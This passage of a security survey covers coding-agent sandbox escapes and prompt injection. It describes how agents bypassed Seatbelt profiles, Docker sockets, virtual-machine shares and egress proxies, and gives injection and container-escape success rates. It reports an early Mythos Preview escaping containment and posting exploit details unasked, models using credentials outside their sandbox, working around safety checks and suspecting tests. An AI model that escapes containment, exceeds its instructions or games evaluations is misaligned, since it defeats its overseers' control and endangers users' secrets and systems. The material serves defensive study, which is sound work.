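macOS has its own protection against this. It marks files that a sandboxed program creates, and Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications, refuses to run marked files. But some file systems cannot store the mark, and in July 2023 Apple repaired a flaw that took advantage of this. According to Lisichkin, the repair did not protect Antigravity, because its profile still allowed every operation the attack needed.

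The attack worked only if the user had turned Secure Mode off, turned the terminal sandbox on, and let commands run without approval. Secure Mode is on by default, so new users were not at risk. Those at risk had turned on the sandbox for its intended purpose, so they could stop approving commands. Google lowered the severity of this report without fixing the flaw, as it had done with the task file.

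Lisichkin recommends starting from a profile that denies everything, and warns that developers may spend a week tracing crashes and hangs to permissions they forgot to grant. He also argues that any sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents. His tests support the first recommendation better than the second, since this escape did not work on Codex, Cursor or Gemini CLI, which all start from a profile that denies everything.

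Cursor's sandbox was weak in a different way, because the harness based some of its rules on information from the agent. Ravia (2026), in *DuneSlide*, describes two flaws found by the AI lab he heads at the network security company Cato. Cursor let each command write in its working directory, normally the project folder. But the agent could name a different directory, and Cursor would make that writable too without checking where it was. A steered agent could therefore write anywhere the user could, including over Cursor's own sandbox program. Once it had overwritten that program, its commands ran without a sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and notes that the user only has to enter a harmless prompt for the attack to work.

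The other DuneSlide flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involved symbolic links. Cursor checked where a link led before its file tool wrote through it. If Cursor could not work out the destination, for example because it lacked permission to read a folder on the path, it checked the link's own path instead. That path was inside the project, so the write went ahead. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman had found that most agents made the same mistake when the destination did not exist yet.

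Agents create new files all the time, so a harness cannot refuse every path that does not exist. It can instead work out the real location of the folder that will contain the file, and refuse the write if that fails.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's 13 sandbox-escape reports cover five products, with four reports for Claude Code, three for Codex, and two each for Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They explain that agents usually build a new sandbox profile for each command so that the rules fit the current workspace. An attacker can exploit this by influencing the values that go into the profile. Two such values were Cursor's working directory and the link that extended Claude Code's temporary folder to the whole disk. In both cases the operating system correctly enforced a rule that the harness had calculated wrongly. A harness could avoid this by fixing the list of writable folders, based on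 the user's choices, before the agent reads anything.

Cato reported the DuneSlide flaws to Cursor on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later, saying its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones such as the server for Linear, a project-tracking service. Cato took the matter to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports, and Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0 on 2 April.

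The first rejection is hard to defend, because a sandbox is meant to limit an agent that somebody has steered, and text in a project tracker is an obvious way to steer one. The 9.8 score is also questionable. A score that high implies an easy attack, but Ravia does not report how often a model followed the hidden instructions.

### The Docker service

A process sandbox does not restrict services that were already running on the host, even when they accept requests from a sandboxed program. Docker is the most important example, because many developers have it installed and it can do far more than the agent is supposed to.

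Programs control Docker through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains why access to this socket amounts to full control of the host. The service behind it runs as root, the administrator account that can read and change everything, and it will share any folder on the host with a new container. A program that can't open a protected file can therefore have Docker start a container with that file inside, and read it there. This makes the service a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control it.

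On a Mac, Docker runs inside a virtual machine, so a program that controls Docker does not get root access to the Mac itself. But Docker Desktop shares the user's home folder with that virtual machine, and the home folder usually holds the access keys and browser data an attacker wants. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reached this folder from Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The three sandboxes blocked the agent's direct writes outside the workspace, but the agent used Docker to make those changes instead.

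The attack required Docker Desktop to be running. It also required the user to have enabled network access for the agent, because macOS treats connecting to this kind of socket as network use.

Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid a bounty, but classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE. The Gemini CLI team answered that its documentation already described the risk.

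OpenAI reasoned that Codex's current permission model blocks local sockets unless the user's profile allows them. If so, the default is now safe. But Lisichkin had only turned on general network access in his test. A developer who does that so the agent can download packages has no reason to think it also gives the agent control of Docker. Calling the problem a matter of configuration was therefore too generous to the product.

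The simplest fix is to require separate permission for the Docker socket. AI-Jail, a sandboxing tool, adopted this in July 2026 and now gives the agent Docker access only if the user opts in after a warning. But developers whose projects run in containers will often opt in, and withholding the socket doesn't help if the Docker service can be reached another way. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-9074, that let a malicious container reach the service and start more containers without being given the socket.

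Docker Sandboxes, Docker's own agent product, gives each agent a private Docker service inside a small virtual machine. The agent can then build and run containers without touching the host's service. This is better than blocking the socket because it keeps the feature developers want.

Other local services may need the same attention. Cohen and colleagues mention package managers, cloud tools, build services, phone emulators and local databases as programs that could act on behalf of a sandboxed agent. A sandbox that blocks only Docker's socket is again using a denylist, so its makers have to know what every developer has installed.

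### Virtual machines that shared too much of the disk

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* stated that the virtual machine could access nothing on the host except the user's chosen folder and a settings folder.

In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an escape that contradicted this statement. The Hacker News reports that Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire disk. Only the virtual machine's root account could see the shared disk, but anyone who became root could read and change all of the Mac user's files.

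A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent become root. The flaw was in code for editing network packets that ordinary users normally can't reach. But Cowork's virtual machine let users create private namespaces, inside which they have the network permissions the attack needs. Techzine reports a severity score of 7.8 and dates the patch to mid-June 2026.

Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that patching is not enough because similar flaws regularly appear in this part of Linux. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected with the virtual machine, or at least making the rest of the disk read-only to it. It also advises Anthropic to prevent ordinary users from creating namespaces and the kernel from loading extra modules automatically.

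Sharing fewer folders is the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage from kernel flaws that nobody has found yet. When the whole disk was shared, the virtual machine protected the user's files little better than a container would have, because one Linux kernel flaw was enough to expose them in either design. Researchers have since measured how often models can escape containers unaided.

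Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had run Cowork locally. At the time of the disclosure, the current version ran tasks in the cloud by default. This removed the problem for people who used the default, but The Hacker News reported that those who ran Cowork locally were still exposed.

Local use has shrunk since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, it remains available only for existing desktop installations, and on the individual Pro and Max plans only for tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and it can open local files only through the desktop app and only in folders the user has connected. This reduces privacy, because any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers.

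Anthropic's decision not to fix the local version is hard to justify, because Anthropic chose what to share with the virtual machine and had told users that the design would protect them even if Claude misbehaved. That is true even though the kernel flaw was not Anthropic's fault and an attacker had to steer the agent first.

Practical problems also led Anthropic to move parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine (VM). At first the whole agent ran inside the VM, so Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host, where Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. It also moved local MCP servers, partly because some must work with programs on the host. Code that Claude writes still runs inside the VM. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal, but the move leaves Cowork's file tools outside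 the VM, as in Claude Code.

Docker Sandboxes had a similar failure two months after SharedRoot. In September 2026, Docker warned that malicious code in one of its virtual machines on a Mac could read or change files on the host outside the shared project folder. The Hacker News reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-77179, is rated critical and gives the attacker the rights of the account that runs the virtual machine.

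Shared folders also bring back the problem of symbolic links, because even a virtual machine with its own kernel can depend on the host to interpret file paths correctly. Docker listed several related fixes in November. Its copy command now stops links in a shared folder from leading to other places on the host, and a sandbox will not start if one of its saved folders now points to a different location.

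### Network filters and approved destinations

An agent that can't escape its sandbox may still be able to send out data it has read. Vendors try to prevent this with egress control, which limits the network destinations a sandboxed program can contact.

The proxy that applies these rules in Claude Code's sandbox has had at least two serious flaws. SecurityWeek reports that one flaw caused the proxy to allow all outgoing traffic under a setting meant to block it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-66479, on 26 November 2025.

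The researcher Aonan Guan found the other flaw, in how the proxy read server names. The attack put a null byte into the name. Some programs treat this character as the end of the text and others read past it, so the proxy could approve one name while the computer connected to another. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* dates the flaw to October 2025, the month Anthropic announced the sandbox. An attacker who combined this flaw with an injection in a GitHub comment could steal a developer's secrets.

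Anthropic fixed the name check in March 2026 through a public code change, but did not announce it. Daily Security Review gives 2.1.88 as the first safe version, while Guan gives 2.1.90. Without an announcement, users who had relied on the filter for five months had no reason to replace keys that might already have leaked.

Filters can also miss a whole type of traffic. Before a program contacts a server, it usually looks up the server's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to these lookups. The name in a lookup can contain data, so information could leave even when the filter blocked the web connection. Docker fixed this in version 0.33.0, according to VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints* (2026).

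An attacker may be able to use an approved destination even when a filter reads every destination correctly. Anthropic describes such a case in Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

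Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means granting every function available there. It fixed the problem by adding another proxy, which accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The agent can still reach the same domain, but requests using the attacker's key are rejected. The token functions much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

That repair was possible because Anthropic controls the service and can tell its own tokens from other people's. Vercel, which runs a cloud sandbox for code, has a harder problem. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes an attack, found by the security startup AIR, that uses digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. A program in the sandbox sends a specially made certificate to an approved server. Processing the certificate makes that server send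 a request containing the stolen data to the attacker's server, so the sandbox never contacts the attacker directly.

The approved server is the confused deputy in this attack because it can contact the attacker, which the sandboxed program cannot do. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. In October 2026, AIR said Vercel had told it that a patch would take time because the company did not yet know how to build one. Vercel can't fix every server its customers might approve, so it would probably have to inspect or block suspicious certificates before they leave the sandbox.

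Agents can also escape a sandbox through a package proxy, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Users can reduce the risk by approving fewer destinations, but an agent that can't download packages will fail at many ordinary tasks.

### Keys that leaked without an escape

Secrets are safest when the agent never has them. Docker Sandboxes keeps access keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent can't find them even if it reads every file in its virtual machine.

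Until 30 November 2026, the proxy could send a key to the wrong place. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved kits, which are packages that set up an agent and are often written by third parties. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that when a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key, but on later runs it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. If a kit's author, or someone who had taken over the kit, changed the destination in an update, the proxy sent the real key there without asking again.

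Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. It affected 13 services, and PCQuest warns that thieves could run up charges or, with a powerful enough GitHub token, reach private source code. The findings do not show that anyone exploited it widely. An attack required a developer to have installed a kit that later turned malicious, which gives attackers fewer opportunities than hiding a sentence on a web page, but they did not have to fool a model.

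Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to destinations the developer has approved for it, and treats a key with no approved destination as missing. Docker had already made a similar change for user-defined secrets on 3 November. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on versions from 0.43.0 up to the fix should consider replacing their keys. The old logs recorded that a connection was allowed but not whether the proxy had added a key to it, so they don't show whether a key leaked.

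### Isolation technology or its connections

Anthropic concluded that the standard isolation tools in its own products held up, while the parts its engineers built around them failed. The cases from other vendors mostly fit this pattern.

| Case | Isolation technology | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity's profile | Seatbelt enforced the profile it received | The profile permitted too much |
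| DuneSlide in Cursor | Seatbelt enforced the profile it received | The harness miscalculated the writable folders and misjudged links |
| Docker socket | The sandbox restricted the agent's own process | A powerful service accepted the agent's requests |
| SharedRoot in Cowork | The virtual machine's kernel failed, but not the virtualisation software | The whole disk was available inside |
| Cowork file upload | The virtual machine held | An approved domain accepted the attacker's key |
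| Claude Code's network flaws | Commands had no direct connection | The proxy misread a setting and a server name |
| Vercel Sandbox | The program stayed inside | An approved server passed data on |
| Docker Sandboxes keys | The virtual machine held | The proxy did not recheck the destination |

SharedRoot is the only case in the table that required a kernel flaw, and even there the shared disk determined how much the attacker gained. Docker's file escape in September is harder to classify, because folder sharing is a basic function of the product, not something its users added.

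These cases are not a random sample, because an auditor can find a mistake in a new harness in days, whereas breaking a mature virtual machine may take months and rare skills. The audits therefore show that most attackers wouldn't need to break the virtual machine as long as vendors keep making mistakes around it that are easier to find, but not that it would withstand a well-funded attacker.

Running the entire agent in a virtual machine that shares only the project folder would have kept the Antigravity, DuneSlide and Docker socket attacks away from the host's other files. It would not have stopped the Cowork upload or the leaked Docker keys, because both products already used virtual machines. To prevent those, the vendor has to control what each connection can do and whose credentials it accepts.

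## Controlled experiments on injection and escape

Most of the audits omit how often a model obeys a planted instruction to run a command and how often an agent with a shell can leave its container without human help. These two rates correspond roughly to c and b in the risk formula, and researchers have mostly measured them in separate experiments.

### Planted commands in rule files

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot in *Your AI, My Shell* with 314 attacks hidden in rule files, which developers download and add to a project to tell an agent how to write code, such as which naming conventions to use. The attacks covered 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of intruders' methods, from listing a machine's settings to stealing credentials. Each attack described an action in neutral technical language, usually leaving the agent to work out the command. The researchers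 asked the agent to reorganise the code of a small project, logged the commands it ran, and counted an attack as successful if a command matched the action described.

The researchers ran most tests with Cursor's Auto setting, in which Cursor picks the model (unrelated to Claude Code's auto mode). Between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five projects the agent was working on. On one project, they also ran the same models in both Cursor and Copilot. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out about three-quarters in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. The success rate evidently depends on the harness as well as the model, so a rate reported for a model alone can be misleading.

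The researchers checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was right in 99.1% of them. The scoring was lenient, because a command could count as a match if it shared a fifth of its words with the expected one, but 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action. The unequal harm of the attacks is a more serious limitation than the lenient scoring. The success rate was 91.1% for commands that explore the machine, some of which an agent might run during ordinary work, but 68.2% for stealing credentials and 55.6% for sending data out.

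The setup also favoured the attacker. Both products ran every command without asking for approval, as many users allow them to. More importantly, an agent is supposed to obey a rule file, and the user's request told it to follow this one. It has no such reason to obey a hidden sentence on a web page, so these rates probably overstate the danger from web pages at the time.

The test was otherwise lenient, since the researchers worded the attacks plainly and tried each one only once. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, they varied the text around the malicious instruction. Versions that presented it as compulsory succeeded 15 to 19 times, while one version without that emphasis succeeded once and another never did. An attacker who tried a few wordings would soon notice the difference.

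The agents also adapted the attacks to the machine. One agent, asked to look for cloud credentials, searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's files are organised. Turning off direct terminal commands would not have helped much. Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction to run a command with one to write malicious code in the project's main program, and the agent wrote it in 88.2% of 314 tests. That code would run whenever the developer started the program.

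### Fixed attacks on the models of 2026

Newer models resist simple attacks like these much better. The security firm Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try prompt injection on AI agents. It collects the attacks that worked on several models and runs them against new ones. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results from July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

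Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases overall and 0.3% in coding scenarios. The rate was 9.2% for the most resistant competing model and between 24% and 53% for most others. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the scenarios and harnesses differ. Still, fixed attacks that once succeeded more than half the time now rarely work on the most resistant models, while several competing models remain fairly easy to inject.

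The rates also depend on which attacks are in the collection. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Some of the rise may come from safeguards added to the September runs, which hand some requests to an older model. A very low rate on a fixed collection is evidence only about the attacks in it.

### Attackers who keep trying

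A single-attempt success rate is an average that includes the wordings that failed. An attacker can discard those, often at no risk, and publish only the one that worked.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. They are lower probably because almost no wording works in some situations, while attacks succeed easily in others. The average success rate then understates the risk for a developer whose work resembles the easy situations.

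Attackers can also learn from their failures. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but that in a graphical environment the attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding by the 200th attempt. Gray Swan has since built a much stronger automated attacker for coding.

The attacker, Shade, learns by practising on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All models reasoned before answering. The probes in the last column are a safeguard that scans tool results for injected instructions.

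| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31 of 40) | 86.9% (40 of 40) | 34.1% (39 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 but did much worse against the stronger one, so the ranking of models depends on the attacker. The probes stopped most individual attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario, so the probes are only a small obstacle to someone who can try 200 times.

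In this test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks requests resembling cyberattacks and passes them to Opus 4.8 to answer, and it passed on about 64% of requests. The classifier is meant to stop people from misusing Claude for hacking, but here it made the product easier to inject. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though this is less impressive than it looks because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

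Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same arrangement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, so the older model should answer less often.

Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to expect a 57% success rate in ordinary use. But a real attacker can practise on their own copy of Claude Code, and then lacks only the details of the victim's project and request. Shade was also at a disadvantage because it learned on older models and did not adjust to the new ones. The number of scenarios where an attack succeeded at least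 once is therefore a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve than the 0.3% from fixed attacks.

Some attacks work even when the model follows no planted instructions. Prompted by a reader, Willison (2026) added a correction that in Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code, the model had never followed an instruction from the website. It had run ordinary code in a folder where the attacker had left a file. Even a perfect score on an injection test would therefore not make a model's shell safe.

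### Whether an agent can leave its container

An attacker who has steered an agent running in a container gains much more if the agent can also break out. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, using SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks built at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each task puts the model in a container with a known weakness.

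Four of the weaknesses are in the orchestration layer, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the container runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings, and six concern the Linux kernel. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving the container access to the Docker socket, which Lisichkin used against three coding agents. Others are software flaws that developers fixed long ago.

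Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined and cannot reach the researchers' own computers. The agent succeeds only if it submits a secret phrase, which is stored in a file inside the virtual machine but outside the container. This makes scoring simple, since the agent cannot get credit for merely claiming to have escaped.

The researchers told each model that it was helping a security company and should break out of its container, but did not tell it which weakness to exploit. The model had a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitored it. Each model had five runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

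An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings. A professional would need under ten minutes for a level 1 task and one to two hours for a level 5 task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually escaped at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each escaped in 40% of runs (plausible range 26% to 56%). Neither escaped at level 4 or 5. Success rose steadily as the models used more tokens. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

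GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened the newer model's skills as an agent. Reluctance may also have contributed. In their logs, GPT-5.2 often refused to continue without proof of authorisation, and it gave up early in 92% of its failed runs. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill, and an attacker may find wording that overcomes the reluctance.

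The researchers also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the weakness. On hard tasks, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate but made little difference to GPT-5's. Opus 4.5 could therefore exploit some flaws that it could not find on its own, and a published advisory might identify such flaws for it.

While building the benchmark, the researchers discovered that models had found four unintended ways out. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and the others used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. The researchers closed these routes, but even specialists building a test of containment had left them open, so a developer who sets up a container in an afternoon will probably overlook more.

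### The benchmark after Mythos Preview

Within two months of publication, much of the benchmark was too easy for newer models. The researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a limit of 100 million tokens, forty times the original. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5.

The paper compares this 100%, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, with 56% for Opus 4.5, which is the share of runs that succeeded. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, so it succeeded in 84% of them. Elsewhere the paper gives Opus 4.5's rate as 49%, perhaps because errors interrupted 13 of its runs. The larger token limit may also explain part of the gain. Even so, Mythos Preview solved tasks that the best earlier models had never solved, and Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models failed in about a third of their runs with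 the same large limit.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model tried an exploit that crashed the container or the virtual machine, and then could not run any more commands. Crashes also ended about half to two-thirds of the failed runs of the other three models. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable for measuring escape, but a crash can itself be harmful. Of 75 crashes in the longer runs, 18 made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, which on a shared server would interrupt other people's work.

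These results do not measure how likely an agent is to escape a patched and carefully configured container, which would have none of the 18 weaknesses the researchers planted. Each weakness had a known exploit, and the models may have learned about many of them in training. The benchmark also does not cover virtual machine escapes or Seatbelt. The results do show that an ordinary configuration mistake or a late update now gives a capable agent a good chance of escaping. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded permissions.

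The Insider's *Новая модель ИИ Anthropic «сбежала» из изолированного компьютера* describes a different test, which Anthropic ran on an early version of Mythos Preview. The model worked on a secured computer that could contact only a few approved services. Anthropic asked it to escape and notify a researcher, and it gained broad internet access and notified the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted technical details of the escape on several obscure public websites. A single case can't establish a success rate, but this one shows that an agent can exceed its instructions after it escapes.

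### Whether an agent escapes when nobody asks

Telling an agent to escape tests its skill, but not whether it would break out during ordinary work. Anthropic came closer to testing this in November 2026 with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox, so completing the work conflicted with respecting the boundary. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

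| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, because Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity. Anthropic seems to have made its newer models less likely to escape a sandbox when they can.

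Another possible explanation is that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. But Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate and voiced suspicion less often, so recognition probably does not explain most of the improvement. It could still explain some, since a model can suspect a test without saying so.

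These rates apply only to tasks designed to tempt the model, and everyday rates are far lower. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. That figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught, and most of the work gave the model no reason to cross a boundary. During testing, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but its own evaluations had missed the behaviour, and it has since added measures of sandbox escape to its automated audit.

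### Combining injection and escape

Multiplying an injection rate by an escape rate would not give a reliable chance of a complete break-in, because the rates come from different models and the second step may depend on the first. A model that will run one planted command may still refuse a long series of steps to attack its own container. But an attacker often doesn't need such a series. Liu and colleagues tested agents that ran commands directly, with no container to escape. Many of the audited sandboxes failed because a program on the host ran a file the agent had written, a route that SandboxEscapeBench does not measure.

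Rashidi describes the coding-agent category at Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2026 hacking contest that pays contestants for demonstrating previously unknown flaws. The category required attackers to complete more of the attack chain. An entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, and exploit a flaw in the agent during a common task. Getting the model to misbehave was not enough, and attacks that needed permission checks turned off did not count.

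Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One bug in Codex earned $40,000, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendor already knew about. The rules excluded the permissive settings in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the contest results show better than the injection rates do that ordinary use can lead to a real breach. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because skilled people prepared the attacks to win a prize.

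Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on the same benchmark. A company choosing a coding agent can compare how several models respond to the same injections, but it still has no comparable figures for ranking the products' sandboxes.

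## Incidents in which attackers used other people's agents

In real incidents, attackers have used other people's coding agents in two ways. Some already had malicious code on a developer's machine and used it to start the agents installed there. Others had no access to the machine and planted text for an agent to read, hoping it would run commands for them. Few cases are documented, and in most of them the harm was small or hard to trace to the agent.

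### Malicious code that started installed agents

In July 2025, an attacker added code to the VS Code extension of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in its build system. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

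The altered version reached users, but AWS found that a syntax error in the attacker's code had stopped it from running. The agent never received the prompt, so nobody knows whether it would have followed the instructions.

A month later, attackers did serious harm through Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an automated check that inserted the titles of pull requests into a shell command. An attacker put commands in a title, gained control of the project's automation, and stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

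On 26 August 2025, the attackers used the token to publish altered versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for about four hours. During installation, a script ran under the developer's account, outside any agent's sandbox. It searched the computer for secrets, tried to get AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that Nx's editor extension installed the update automatically for some people.

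TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 public repositories of stolen data, while Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* reports thousands. GitHub hid the repositories the next morning, more than ten hours after the first malicious version appeared. On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public. The harm is well documented, but how much the agents contributed to it is not. Strumpflohner says only that the script attempted to use AI tools, and gives no figure for how often the tools carried out its instructions.

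An attack in February 2026 relied more heavily on agents. Someone stole an access token from the project behind Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner, and published two altered versions of its editor extension on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors based on VS Code. According to an analysis by the security firm Socket, summarised in blog.stephane-robert.info's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, the extension tried to start five agents, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, in their most permissive modes. It used a prompt of about 2,000 words with instructions to collect credentials and send them out.

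The versions were online for about 34 hours. NIST's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* advises anyone with the affected extension to remove it immediately. Nobody has published the number of installations or confirmed a theft. In the second version, the attackers told the agents to upload their findings to a GitHub repository with a fixed name. Nobody has found a public repository with that name, which is some evidence that the second version failed. It is weaker evidence that the first failed, because there the attackers told the agents to use any channel available.

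The Trivy attack also shows a weakness in protections that depend on the user's settings. Whoever starts an agent can usually choose its permission mode, so malware can start it with approval prompts off even if the developer always keeps them on. Only a restriction that the developer's account cannot change, such as one locked by an administrator, would still apply.

### Public text that reached an agent

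Attackers probably compromised Cline, one of the open-source agents that Ben Simon tested, through an agent that sorted the project's GitHub issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that Cline set up Claude for this job in December 2025 and gave it a shell to investigate issues, which any GitHub user could open. Rizwan calls such an arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

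The automated job could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (a store of files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker who got Claude to run commands could plant files in the cache, and the publishing job would run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens. The attacker could then use the tokens to publish a version of Cline that ran malicious code on the machines of everyone who installed it.

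The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that Pirch and colleagues examined. The version remained available for about eight hours.

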